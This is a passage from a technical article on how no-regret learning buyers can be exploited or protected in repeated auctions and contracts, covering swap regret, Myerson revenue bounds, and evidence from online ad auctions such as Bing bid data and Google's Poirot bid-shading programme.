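The worker could have kept another 7,200 by stopping work when the pay stopped. But an employer who expected that would have offered 20% throughout, and the worker would have gained nothing. The worker benefits here because the employer can count on the worker's mistake. In Guruganesh and colleagues' own construction with $n$ effort levels, the employer's payoff rises by a factor of order $n$ and the worker's by a factor of order $\log n$.

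### Predictable or exploitable?

Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, argue that mean-based learners are more predictable than other no-regret learners but not necessarily exploitable. Choosing such a rule is like making the first move in a Stackelberg game, and they note that the learner and the other player sometimes both benefit. The contract example supports this. They also cite research on price competition between sellers, although sellers who both earn more may do so at their customers' expense.

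How predictable these learners are depends partly on what they can see. Durmann and Kleber study learners that see only the results of their own actions and don't know the horizon. Such a learner can't reliably avoid every action whose average payoff trails the best one's by much less than $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds. The guarantee for their version of EXP3 is far weaker than this limit allows. With two actions and a million rounds, it ensures only that an action trailing by an average of 0.44 per round has at most a 44% chance of being picked. Their algorithm may well be easier to predict in practice, but a counterparty can't use the guarantee to predict it.

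The main evidence offered against exploitability is that a mean-based learner has low external regret in the small game from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, where the other player switches actions halfway through. But for nearly all of the second half, the learner earns about 0 per round when another action would have earned 1. External regret doesn't count this loss, so low external regret is weak evidence that nobody has exploited the learner.

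The pricing results are harder to reconcile with Durmann and Kleber's claim. Full extraction leaves the buyer hardly better off than not trading. No fixed price could leave a sensible buyer worse off, so the buyer gets nothing in return for being predictable. They note that auctions differ from the games where both sides may benefit.

The two cases differ in where the counterparty's extra income comes from. An employer must pay for high effort before it can benefit from the worker's habits, and that effort creates surplus that the best fixed contract would not have. The employer can stop paying the worker but can't charge them. A sale, by contrast, creates a surplus of at most $v$ per round, so once the item sells in every round, the seller can earn more only by leaving the buyer with less.

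Nor does a buyer with a fixed value have to be mean-based to be predictable, since Okumura's result covers every no-regret rule.

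## Learning rules that cap the counterparty's gain

A buyer who gets a new value each round can avoid the luring attacks while still using no-regret learning. Several no-regret rules limit a seller to Myerson revenue, or a counterparty in other games to its Stackelberg value. Most of them compare the learner's play with more alternatives than repeating one action in every round. The least demanding rule instead changes what the buyer learns.

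### Swap regret

Swap regret is the total a learner could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, with a separate replacement for each action:

$$S_T \;=\; \sum_a \max_b \sum_{t:\,a_t = a} \big[u(b, m_t) - u(a, m_t)\big].$$

External regret forces the same replacement $b$ on every action, so it can never exceed swap regret.

In this example, a buyer who values the item at 1/2 can stay out or choose between two versions of a high bid, as in the staggered luring schedule. Version A gives the item away for the first 4,000 of 12,000 rounds and then charges 1. Version B offers nothing for the first 4,000 rounds, gives the item away for the next 4,000 and then charges 1. The table shows each version's payoff per round and what a mean-based buyer chooses.

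| Rounds | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Buyer's choice | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4,000 | 0.5 | 0 | A | 2,000 |
| 4,001–6,000 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A | −1,000 |
| 6,001–8,000 | −0.5 | 0.5 | B | 1,000 |
| 8,001–12,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B | −2,000 |

The buyer pays 6,000 for items worth 6,000. Its external regret is zero because staying out or always choosing B would also have earned zero, and always choosing A would have lost 2,000.

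Swap regret is computed separately for the rounds with A and those with B. The buyer gained 1,000 in the rounds with A, and no replacement would have done better. It lost 1,000 in the rounds with B, when staying out would have lost nothing. Its swap regret is 1,000, or $T/12$. A rule whose swap regret grows more slowly than $T$ can't keep playing this way as $T$ grows.

The buyer stuck with B because B's past total included free items from rounds 4,001 to 6,000, when the buyer was paying for A. Under swap regret, B's total includes only the rounds in which the buyer used B. That total reaches zero at round 10,000, and the buyer should stop using B then.

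In 2007, Blum and Mansour published a method for keeping swap regret low. The learner runs one copy of a no-regret rule for each action, and each copy learns what to play in place of its own action. In every round, the learner solves a small system of equations to find action probabilities that stay the same after each copy redistributes its own action's probability. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) gives the bound on swap regret as order $\sqrt{TN \log N}$ for $N$ actions over $T$ rounds. That is $\sqrt{N}$ times the usual bound for external regret, or about ten times with 100 possible bids.

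### The cap at the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a counterparty facing a learner with no swap regret earns at most its Stackelberg value per round, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The reasoning is short. Group the rounds by the learner's action. Let $w_a$ be the share of rounds with action $a$, and let $\alpha_a$ be the counterparty's average strategy in those rounds. If $u_L$ is the learner's payoff, then for every other action $b$,

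$$w_a\,\big[u_L(\alpha_a, b) - u_L(\alpha_a, a)\big] \;\le\; \frac{S_T}{T} \;\to\; 0.$$

So either the learner hardly ever uses $a$, or $a$ is almost a best response to $\alpha_a$. In the second case, the counterparty could have committed to $\alpha_a$ from the start and earned about as much, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same holds for every group of rounds, so the counterparty gains nothing in the long run by varying its strategy over time.

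This also explains why a learner with only two actions needs no special rule. Its regret for not always playing one action comes entirely from the rounds when it played the other, so low external regret means low swap regret.

Conversely, Mansour and colleagues prove that if a learning rule has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which the counterparty earns $R/2$ more than its Stackelberg value. In this game, the learner's payoffs come from that sequence, and the counterparty's payoff is half of what the learner would have gained by swapping actions. A learner that best responds never gains by swapping, so the Stackelberg value is at most zero. Applied to the table above, the construction gives the counterparty 500.

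A learner therefore needs low swap regret to have this protection in every game. But games that reward the counterparty for the learner's mistakes are unusual, and a rule with high swap regret may still be safe in an ordinary auction.

### Comparing play at different values

When the buyer's value changes each round, low swap regret at each value is not enough to limit the seller to what a fixed price would earn. In the two-bid luring auction, a buyer with value 1/2 bids 1 in all 12,000 rounds and ends with zero surplus, the same as if it had stayed out. At the other values, replacing one bid with another would not have increased the buyer's surplus either. Swap regret is therefore zero at every value, but the seller earns 4,000 instead of the 3,000 that a fixed price would bring.

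At value 1/4, the same buyer stopped bidding at round 8,000. Braverman and colleagues design a bidder that uses what it would do at lower values. It runs one copy of a no-regret rule for each value, and each copy chooses among the possible bids and one extra option for each lower value. Choosing the option for 1/4 means bidding whatever the copy for 1/4 would bid now. That copy may in turn choose the option for a still lower value, but the copy for the lowest value can only choose a bid. Only the copy for the buyer's true value learns from the result.

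In the luring auction, bidding 1 and acting as if the value were 1/4 do equally well for the copy for value 1/2 until round 8,000, when both have a total of 2,000. After that, bidding 1 loses 1/2 per round and the other option loses nothing, so the buyer soon drops out. If we ignore the short delay before this happens, the seller earns 2,000 between rounds 6,001 and 8,000 and at most 1,000 afterwards, from rounds in which the value is 1. The seller therefore earns at most 3,000 in total, which is what the best fixed price would have earned.

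The proof covers every seller strategy, including those that react to the buyer's bids. If a buyer never regrets failing to act like a lower-value buyer, it satisfies the same constraints as a rational buyer in a truthful auction, where bidding one's real value is best. Comparing the buyer with lower-value buyers restores the term $u_j$ that was missing from the linear program for buyers that never overbid. Braverman and colleagues then average the buyer's results at each value and turn these averages into a menu for a one-off sale. A rational buyer might prefer an option meant for a higher value, but that option costs more, so the menu earns at least as much per round as the seller did, apart from a small regret term. Since no one-off menu can earn more than Myerson revenue, the seller's revenue per round can't exceed it by more than that term.

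The seller's total exceeds $T$ times the Myerson revenue by at most $m\delta/q_{\min}$, where $m$ is the number of values, $\delta$ is the regret bound of the underlying rule, and $q_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest value. In the example, this limit is $12\delta$. If some values are very rare, the buyer can play arbitrarily at those values, and the limit becomes order $m\sqrt{\delta T}$, which grows like $T^{3/4}$ with a standard rule.

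A variant works for several competing buyers. Each copy then has an option for every value, including higher ones, so the chain of references can loop. The buyer either follows the chain until it reaches a bid or solves a system of equations. If all the buyers use this variant, the seller can't earn more in the long run than by holding Myerson's optimal auction every round.

### Regret over whole plans

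Mansour and colleagues look for a version of swap regret that works in every Bayesian game, where each round the learner privately receives a new type, such as a value. They treat the learner's move as a plan that specifies an action for each type.

In the luring auction, the buyer uses two plans. It bids 1 at every value until round 8,000, and from then on it bids 1 only if its value is 1/2 or 1. The buyer uses the second plan only while the seller overcharges, so the earlier free items don't offset that plan's losses. Replacing the second plan with one that bids 1 only at value 1 would save the buyer 1/2 in a quarter of the last 4,000 rounds, or 500 in total.

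When bids are random, different mixes of plans can produce the same bids. For example, a buyer with two possible values who bids high half the time at each may be mixing "always high" with "always low", or "high only at the low value" with "high only at the high value". Swapping plans could have different effects in the two cases. Polytope swap regret splits each round's play into pure plans in whatever way makes the final regret smallest, where regret is measured against the best replacement for each pure plan. If a learning rule keeps this regret low, the counterparty earns no more than the Bayesian Stackelberg value in the long run. In trade with fresh values, that is Myerson revenue.

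Mansour and colleagues leave open whether every safe rule must have low polytope swap regret, but they prove that it must have low linear swap regret, a weaker condition. Linear swap regret measures how much more the learner would have earned by applying one fixed linear transformation to its plan in every round. "At value 1/2, do whatever I do at value 1/4" is such a transformation, so Braverman and colleagues' comparison is a special case. Low linear swap regret does not make a rule safe in every Bayesian game, but in auctions, low regret on Braverman and colleagues' comparison is enough.

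The running time and regret bound of Mansour and colleagues' rule both grow with the number of pure plans, which is $N^C$ for $N$ actions and $C$ types. With 11 bids and 10 values, there are about 26 billion plans. Mansour and colleagues suspect that some exponential growth is unavoidable for polytope swap regret. Zhao reports that Arunachaleswaran, Collina and others (2025) avoided this by using a different measure, profile swap regret, which an efficient algorithm can keep low and which also protects learners in Bayesian games.

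In an earlier paper, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) judge rules by the learner's own payoff. As Okumura describes it, they study rules that are Pareto-optimal across the counterparty's possible payoffs, meaning that no other rule does better against one kind of counterparty without doing worse against another. The counterparty in their model knows the learner's payoffs, whereas a seller usually has to discover the buyer's value.

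### Learning over quantiles

According to Zhao, *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) showed how a buyer in an auction can avoid this machinery. The buyer learns a single bidding curve instead of keeping a separate record for each value. The curve is described by the share of the buyer's value distribution that goes with each bid. For instance, with possible bids of 0, 1/2 and 1, the shares (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) mean that the buyer bids 0 when its value is in the lowest 60% of the distribution, 1/2 in the next 30% and 1 in the top 10%.

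The buyer updates these shares by online gradient descent. After each round, it adjusts them slightly in the direction that would have raised its expected payoff most. If the new shares are invalid, it replaces them with the nearest valid ones. Kumar and colleagues proved that when all bidders in first-price auctions learn this way, a seller who keeps changing the reserve price averages no more than Myerson revenue in the long run.

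Zhao proves that a buyer can adapt any no-regret rule to replace gradient descent. The buyer treats the probabilities the rule assigns to the bids as shares of the value distribution, and feeds the rule the gradient of the expected payoff instead of the usual payoffs. This change makes multiplicative weights safe, although its ordinary form is easy to exploit.

This is because the gradient depends on the buyer's value at the cut-offs between bids. When the rule compares two neighbouring bids, it credits the higher one only with the gain it would bring to a buyer whose value is exactly at the cut-off between them.

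Suppose the seller runs the two-bid luring auction and the buyer's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best fixed price is 1/2, which earns 3,000 over 12,000 rounds. In the luring auction, a mean-based buyer that runs a separate copy of its learning algorithm for each value pays about 4,160, if we ignore the time each copy takes to react. A buyer that applies multiplicative weights to quantiles, with a step size of 0.0076, pays about 970.

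During the free half, this buyer's cut-off falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. A free item is worth almost nothing to a buyer at that cut-off, so the high bid gains almost no more credit. When the price jumps to 1, a buyer at the cut-off loses almost 1 per purchase, and the small credit soon runs out. The cut-off is back at 0.5 after about 620 rounds. Under the ordinary rule, a buyer with value 0.5 would keep paying for all 6,000 rounds.

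### How regret limits revenue

Zhao's proof extends an identity that Kumar and colleagues found for a single buyer in first-price auctions. Let $\pi_t$ be the buyer's shares in round $t$, $q_t(\pi)$ its expected payoff from shares $\pi$, and $e$ the strategy of bidding 0 at every value. For one buyer,

$$\nabla q_t(\pi_t)\cdot(e - \pi_t) \;=\; \mathrm{Rev}_t - \widetilde{\mathrm{Rev}}_t.$$

$\mathrm{Rev}_t$ is the seller's expected revenue in that round. $\widetilde{\mathrm{Rev}}_t$ is the revenue of a hypothetical auction that gives out the item as often at each value as the seller's auction does, but charges truthful prices, under which buyers do best by reporting their real values.

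For example, suppose values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the buyer bids 1 whenever its value is above 0.4. If the seller charges 1, it earns 0.6 on average. The truthful price for the same sales is 0.4, which would earn 0.24, so the seller gets 0.36 more than it would at the truthful price. If the seller gives the item away, the difference is −0.24. The seller can therefore overcharge in some rounds by undercharging in others, and the rest of the proof limits how much the overcharges can exceed the discounts.

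The left side of the identity, added up over all rounds, is the underlying rule's regret for not having chosen the zero bid every time. A no-regret rule keeps this below its bound, $\mathrm{Reg}$. The imaginary auction is truthful, so it never earns more than Myerson revenue, $\mathrm{Mye}$. Together these give

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Rev}_t \;\le\; \mathrm{Mye}\cdot T + \mathrm{Reg}.$$

With $n$ buyers who all learn this way, their regret bounds add up, and $\mathrm{Mye}$ becomes the revenue of the optimal auction for all of them. If they use multiplicative weights and there are about $K$ possible bids, the seller's total is at most

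$$\mathrm{Mye}\cdot T + O\big(n\sqrt{T \log K}\big).$$

With 101 possible bids and a million rounds, the standard regret bound limits the extra revenue to about 8,600 per buyer, or less than 0.01 per round. Each buyer's regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$, and Zhao shows that no rule can guarantee a lower order in this setting. The protection therefore does not increase the order of the buyer's worst-case regret.

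The guarantee needs two assumptions about the auction:

- Raising a bid never lowers the chance of winning. A higher chance of winning is worth more to a buyer with a higher value, so some best strategy always bids at least as much at higher values. The buyer therefore loses nothing by considering only strategies of this kind, which are the only ones that shares can describe.
- A bid of zero costs nothing. Otherwise the seller could charge an entry fee that the identity doesn't account for.

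First-price, second-price and all-pay auctions with reserves satisfy both conditions, and the seller can switch between these formats every round. The two-bid luring auction and the auction with falling reserves also satisfy both conditions.

The assumptions about the buyer are harder to meet. The buyer has to know its own value distribution and see, after each round, what every possible bid would have won and cost. In a first-price auction, it can work this out from the highest competing bid or reserve, but an advertiser may see only the result of its own bid. Braverman and colleagues' bidder can learn from that result alone and works for any auction format, but its guarantee is weaker, with a $T^{3/4}$ term instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

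The protection also does not always hold outside auctions. Zhao shows that the form of gradient descent used by Kumar and colleagues can have high swap regret, so by Mansour and colleagues' converse, a counterparty could exploit it in some other games. Even in first-price auctions, nobody has settled whether this algorithm would be safe if the buyer ran a separate copy for each value, without quantiles.

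### Why a fixed value defeats these rules

Okumura shows that a seller can drain any no-regret buyer whose value is fixed of surplus, even one with no swap regret. This may seem to contradict these caps.

Both results hold because the caps are at different levels. If each round's value is 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability, the cap is the Myerson revenue of 0.2, so the seller can get at most two-thirds of the average surplus. If the value is fixed at 0.4, the Stackelberg value of the game between this buyer and the seller is also 0.4. Okumura points out that a cap at this level does not protect the buyer, since it equals the whole surplus.

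The same thing happens to the quantile bound. If nearly all of a buyer's value distribution lies close to 0.4, the Myerson revenue from that distribution is also close to 0.4.

Every form of swap regret, like external regret, holds the seller's actual prices fixed, so comparing play at different values doesn't measure what a buyer loses by revealing its value to a seller that tests for it. At a fixed price of 0.39, for example, a buyer that acted as if its value were 0.2 would never have bought.

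The rules in this section therefore suit a bidder that is anonymous or whose value changes, but they do not protect a bidder with a steady value and a recognisable account from surplus extraction.

### Policy regret

Policy regret, which takes account of how the seller would have reacted to a different action, looks like the natural repair.

But it also misses what the buyer loses by revealing its value. A buyer that holds out during the seller's test and buys once the price has fallen can earn far more than one that always buys, but the benchmark only includes plans that repeat a single action. To capture this loss, it would have to include plans that change over time.

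Arora and colleagues proved that even the version with single actions cannot be guaranteed in general. The earlier seller kept its price at 0.1 only if the buyer's first bid was 0.1, but another seller could reward a first bid of 0.4 instead. The right first bid earns the buyer about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds and the wrong one almost nothing, and the buyer can't tell which seller it faces before it bids. Even if it chooses its first bid at random, it earns on average about 1,500 less than the right bid would have earned against at least one of the sellers. This loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds because the buyer can't change its first bid.

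Okumura responds to this impossibility by assuming that any seller that adapts to the buyer knows the buyer's rule and is trying to maximise revenue. This excludes both sellers in the example, because a seller trying to maximise revenue has no reason to give up 0.3 per round to reward an arbitrary opening bid. Against a revenue-maximising seller, a buyer can protect itself by committing to explore-exploit-punish, because a seller that worsens its terms then loses all later trade.

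## Automated bidding in online advertising

Online advertising is the real market closest to the theory. An advertiser may enter thousands of auctions a day, software often chooses its bids, and the company that runs the auctions can record every one. How far the theory applies depends on whether bidding software behaves like a no-regret learner and whether sellers adjust their terms to each bidder's past behavior. Evidence on the first question comes mainly from a 2015 study of search ads, and evidence on the second mostly from documents in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

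### Regret in Bing's search auctions

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, analysed a week of bids on Bing. They picked nine accounts from one industry that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, because these advertisers were more likely to be using software. Each account had many listings, which are individual ads with their own bids.

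The difficulty is that regret depends on what a click is worth to the advertiser, and only the advertiser knows that. Nekipelov and colleagues therefore work out how much regret the bids would imply at every possible value. Let $\Delta P(b)$ be the extra clicks per auction that a fixed bid of $b$ would have brought, and $\Delta C(b)$ the extra cost. An advertiser with value $v$ per click has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ per auction if

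$$v\,\Delta P(b) - \Delta C(b) \;\le\; \varepsilon \quad \text{for every bid } b.$$

Suppose a higher bid would have brought 100 more clicks over the week for another $60. An advertiser that doesn't regret not bidding higher must value a click at 60 cents or less. If a lower bid would have lost 100 clicks and saved $40, a click must be worth at least 40 cents to the advertiser, so the value lies between 40 and 60 cents.

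Now suppose the 100 extra clicks would have cost only $30. No value per click is both above 40 cents and below 30, so the advertiser must have some regret. The regret is smallest if the advertiser values a click at 35 cents, in which case either change would have gained it $5.

For each listing, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value that minimizes regret, measured as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. All nine accounts show a similar pattern. This minimum regret is below 0.01% for almost 30% of listings and spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% for the rest.

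The 30% is a share of listings, not of advertisers. It is also a generous estimate, because the method gives each listing whichever value makes its bids look best. An advertiser could have low regret without using a learning rule, if it found a good bid by other means. An advertiser using a no-regret rule could also have high regret over one week, because such rules guarantee low regret only in the long run. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that many of the remaining listings were still in a learning phase.

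The study also can't distinguish a mean-based rule from one with no swap regret, although a seller can lure only bidders who use the mean-based rule. Because it holds reserve prices fixed, it can't show whether Bing would have changed them if an advertiser had bid differently.

The average bid was about 60% of the estimated value, and an advertiser on Bing never pays more than its bid for a click. If the estimated values are right, these advertisers kept roughly 40% or more of what a click was worth to them, so the auctions took far less than their full surplus.

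Okumura's seller has to run a long test to find a buyer's value, but an auctioneer with bidding records can narrow it down from the buyer's ordinary bids. In the example above, the auctioneer would learn that a click is worth between 40 and 60 cents without changing any prices.

### Bidding towards a target

Many advertisers now give a bidding tool a budget and a target instead of stating a value per click, and the tool chooses each bid. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, discussed below, studies markets where advertisers require a minimum return on their spending.

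This changes the learner's goal. Suppose an advertiser gains $40 from each sale and asks for as many sales as possible at an average cost of at most $30. The tool may pay $45 for one sale if another costs only $15, even though the first loses the advertiser $5 and would count as a mistake for a learner in the theory.

If sellers raise their prices until the average cost reaches $30, the tool still meets its target and keeps bidding. The advertiser keeps $10 per sale only because it set the target below $40. With a target of $40, it could have lost its whole surplus even if no seller exploited how the tool learns. For these advertisers, the target may matter more than the learning rule.

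Much less is public about the rules current tools use to reach their targets. The record of the trial against Google describes one bidding tool in unusual detail, but that description dates from 2017 and 2018.

### Reserve prices for individual buyers

Google runs buying tools for advertisers, an exchange called AdX, and an ad server called DFP, which publishers use to sell the space on their pages. In April 2025, a federal court in the Eastern District of Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of this business. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business*, writes that the court found Google had unlawfully tied AdX to DFP and used its control of both to favour itself in auctions. As a result, according to Montoya, Google overcharged publishers and took control of how they priced their space. This harm differs from the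 one in the theory, where a seller drains an advertiser's surplus by studying its bids.

The record does show that sellers could treat buyers differently. In internal slides, Google lists a feature, available only on AdX, that let publishers set a separate reserve price for each buyer. A seller needs something like this to act on what it learns about one buyer. According to the slides, buyers could see the reserve before they bid, which keeps a buyer from accidentally paying more than its value. But a buyer can still face a price just below its value in every round, and by Okumura's argument a no-regret buyer will end up accepting it.

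The evidence for software-adjusted reserves is weaker. A slide that the Justice Department used in the remedies phase shows the label "RPO" in DFP's logic for picking the winning ad, next to example floor prices of $1.00 and $0.90. RPO presumably stands for reserve price optimization, a term that also appears in a lawsuit against Google by a rival exchange, OpenX (2025). Neither the label nor the term indicates what data the software used.

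How much a seller can extract by setting reserve prices from past bids depends heavily on whose bids it uses. A seller that pools everyone's past bids can work out the best single reserve, which earns Myerson revenue. To get close to full extraction with reserve prices alone, it has to tell buyers apart and set each one's reserve from that buyer's own past bids. Showing full extraction would therefore require evidence that individual advertisers' payments approached their values, not just that reserves were based on past bids.

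The court's later ruling is unlikely to settle the matter. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business but spares it from a breakup* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the judge ordered Google to change how its system works but did not break up the company. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge did not order DFP's auction logic to be made open source, which the government had also wanted. An advertiser therefore can't check published code to find out whether its own bids affect its later prices and has to run experiments.

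### How Poirot lowered its bids

Google ran such experiments itself for advertisers. Its buying tool, then called DBM, placed bids on AdX and on other companies' exchanges. Many exchanges were supposed to hold second-price auctions, where an advertiser does best by bidding its full value. If an exchange charges winners more than the second price, an advertiser that bids its full value overpays. A Google programme called Poirot lowered bids on exchanges that did this.

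Google's *Poirot v2.0* (2018), an internal document that became a trial exhibit, sets out the method. It applied only to campaigns with a fixed price per thousand views, and it counted that price as the advertiser's value:

1. Google ran experiments in the background that multiplied bids by different factors below 1.
2. From the results, it estimated how the advertiser's surplus depended on the factor, separately for each exchange and range of bids.
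3. It then used whichever factor gave the highest estimated surplus.

By 2018, many exchanges reported whether each auction was first-price or second-price. On AppNexus, the largest outside exchange, Poirot's new version cut bids to 38% of their original level in auctions labelled first-price, so an advertiser willing to pay $10 would bid $3.80. In auctions labelled second-price, it found no gain from lowering bids and left them unchanged. The labels were not always reliable. By Google's reading, only three of the major outside exchanges seemed to be running true second-price auctions where they said they were.

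A trial in August 2018 compared the new version with the existing one on 1% of traffic. For fixed-price campaigns on outside exchanges, the new version changed the results as follows.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of auctions won | −21.2% |
| Value of the ads won | −13.2% |
| Advertisers' spending | −31.4% |
| Advertisers' surplus | +13.6% |

These figures imply that a simple learning rule lowered advertisers' payments from about 60% of their stated value to about 47%, increasing a surplus that was already substantial. But on one exchange, PubMatic, total surplus fell by 7.8% even though most advertisers there gained.

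### Poirot and the exchanges' response

Poirot resembles Okumura's explore-exploit-punish rule in its first two steps but not in the last.

| Step | Explore-exploit-punish | Poirot |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Tries each action | Tries different bid reductions on each exchange |
| Choose | Settles on the best action | Uses the reduction with the highest estimated surplus |
| If terms worsen | Stops trading | Has no rule for leaving; keeps bidding at whatever level its estimates favour |

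Poirot cut bids because lower bids immediately earned more. It never gave up profitable trades to discourage a seller from worsening its terms. If an exchange raised its reserve to just below an advertiser's value, Poirot would do best, by its own measure, to raise the bid again and accept a tiny surplus. It therefore gives no protection against the kind of patient seller Okumura studies.

The documents suggest that exchanges did respond. Google's 2018 document says that the original launch had twice the measured impact of the new version, yet revenue didn't fall afterwards "because exchanges adapt their pricing models". It mentions soft floors, price levels below which a winning bidder pays its own bid. The quoted remark is the clearest statement in these exhibits that sellers adapted to a learning buyer, but it is made in passing, with no data on what any exchange changed.

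Revenue may instead have held up because advertisers moved their budgets, rather than because exchanges found ways to recover their income. *Poirot to launch 6/19* (Jayaram, 2017), an email thread that became another exhibit, reported the effects a month after the full launch. Advertisers' surplus on the affected exchanges had risen by 12% in experiments. DBM's spending outside AdX fell by about 10% and its spending on AdX rose by about 9%, so total spending stayed level.

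That movement of budgets suggests that competition between exchanges protects buyers, which most of the theory leaves out. A single seller can hold a buyer to almost zero surplus because the buyer's only alternative is to go without. By Google's estimate, 76.5% of DBM's revenue on outside exchanges came from campaigns that were limited by their budgets. When a campaign is limited in this way, a dollar saved on one exchange buys ads on another. To keep such a buyer, an exchange has to leave it at least as much surplus per dollar as its competitors do.

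Poirot also benefited Google. AdX's share of DBM spending rose from 43% to 48% after the first launch, and Google projected that the new version would add $41 million a year to its net revenue. PubMatic's *Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that Google deployed Poirot to thwart header bidding, a technique that lets publishers offer the same ad space to several exchanges at once. OpenX alleges that Google launched Poirot to preserve AdX's monopoly and hid it from OpenX. Both companies are competitors suing Google, and the exhibits don't establish Google's motive because they show that advertisers and AdX both gained.

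OpenX also complains that Poirot did not target AdX even though AdX optimized its reserve prices. Google's document confirms that the new version changed nothing on AdX. Poirot's method would produce this result if AdX was running second-price auctions, because lowering one bid in a second-price auction never increases the bidder's surplus in that auction. The method would miss a reserve that depends on earlier bids. Lower bids in a small experiment hardly change the record from which a seller calculates its reserve, so the price stays the same and the lower bids lose more often.

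Second-price rules have since become less of an issue. AdExchanger's *Thanks to the DOJ, we now know what Google really thought about header bidding* covers Google's long attachment to second-price auctions on AdX, which switched to first-price auctions in 2019, after most other exchanges. In a first-price auction, every advertiser has to learn how far below its value to bid. A seller can then exploit a mean-based buyer by setting a high reserve price and lowering it later.

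### Testing whether a seller uses past bids

An auction is incentive compatible if each bidder does best by bidding its real value. Lahaie and colleagues (2018) were the first to study how a bidder can test whether an auction is incentive compatible when it sees only its own bids and their results, according to *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019). Their experiment covers both the rules of a single auction and the use of a bidder's past bids to set its later reserve prices.

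To test a single auction, the buyer lowers some bids at random and compares their surplus with that of the unchanged bids. If the lowered bids earn more, the auction isn't incentive compatible. Poirot's experiments used this test on a large scale.

To test whether a seller uses past bids, a buyer has to change its bids for long enough to affect the seller's records. Suppose an advertiser values each ad slot at 0.4 and divides its sites into two groups. For a month, it bids 0.4 on the first group and 0.36 on the second. It then bids 0.4 everywhere and compares the two groups' prices. If the seller ignores past bids, the prices should be about the same. If the seller sets each group's reserve at 80% of the previous month's average bid, the advertiser will face a reserve of 0.32 on the first group and 0.288 on the second. When it buys at the reserve, it gains 0.08 per purchase on the first group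 and 0.112 on the second, so a month of slightly lower bids would raise its later gain per purchase by 40%.

Deng and Lahaie (2019) combine the two checks in *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*. Under their standard, truthful bidding should be best in each auction, and a truthful bidder's expected gain should not depend on its past bids.

Whether the advertiser can detect that its past bids affect the reserve depends on how it divides its traffic. If the seller calculates one reserve from both groups together, the average past bid is 0.38 and both groups face a reserve of 0.304. The advertiser sees no difference between the groups and wrongly concludes that its past bids don't affect the reserve. It would do better to compare groups that the seller prices separately, but it may not know which those are.

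Other bidders can also distort the results. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) finds that simple A/B tests of second-price ad auctions are unpredictably biased, whether they split users or advertisers. Automated bidders behave differently when only part of the market changes than when all of it does. Google's engineers had a similar problem with Poirot. In the thread with Jayaram's report, product manager Tobias Maurer explains that they dropped a plan to launch it for only some advertisers because those left out might have outperformed those included. Instead, they phased in the cuts for everyone at the same pace, starting at a quarter of the full effect.

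The test also needs to be fast, because one that takes months costs the bidder money and the seller may change its rules in the meantime. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* uses online learning to search for the most profitable misreport, so that a bidder can reach a confident answer with fewer trials.

These tests detect sellers that react to bids, but a seller can lure a mean-based buyer without reacting. A reserve that falls on a schedule fixed in advance doesn't depend on anyone's bids, so comparing past bids wouldn't detect it. A positive result shows that bidding high today raises prices tomorrow, but not how much of the surplus the seller takes. In the example with a reserve of 80%, the advertiser still keeps a fifth of its value.

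### Misreporting to one's own agent

An advertiser can also change what it tells its own software. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan treat these reports as moves in a separate game between the agents' owners. Each owner tells a learning agent what an item is worth, the agents bid against each other repeatedly, and the owners receive the results. In a companion paper, *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), they find that owners want to report truthfully in first-price auctions but gain by misreporting in second-price auctions. The usual advice about bidding is the opposite, to be truthful only in second-price auctions.

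The reason is how the losing agent learns. Suppose Ana values an item at 0.4 and Ben values it at 0.3, and both report their values truthfully to their agents. In a second-price auction, Ana's agent soon wins nearly every round. After that, every bid by Ben's agent earns nothing, so the agent can't learn which bids are better, and its bids stay scattered below 0.3. Ana pays what Ben's agent bids, which averages less than 0.3.

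Ben can take advantage of this by reporting 0.6. His agent now wins, and Ana's agent now scatters its bids below 0.4. If those bids average 0.25, Ben gains 0.05 per round. If Ana had bid her full value each time, Ben would have lost 0.1 per round by winning.

In a first-price auction, the losing agent has a reason to raise its bids, because it could win at a profit whenever the winner bids below the loser's reported value. The winner therefore ends up paying roughly that value. If Ben reports 0.6 here, he wins at about 0.4 and loses money.

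Misreporting could also help an owner against a seller that tests for the buyer's value. Suppose the value is 0.4 and the owner tells its agent that it is 0.2. The agent then refuses a test price of 0.3, and a seller that follows Okumura's strategy charges about 0.19 from then on. The owner gains 0.21 per round, instead of the 0.01 it would gain by reporting truthfully. A no-regret agent with the true value could not turn down good offers for long enough to keep the price this low. But if the seller charged 0.3 whatever the buyer did, the misinformed agent would never buy, and the owner would miss out on a gain of 0.1 per round.

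It also works only if the seller can't see the report. An advertiser that uses the ad seller's own bidding tool gives the seller its target. If the seller used that target to set prices, the advertiser would have no private value left for a test to discover, and its main way to keep some of the surplus would be to understate the target.

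## How language-model agents bargain and learn

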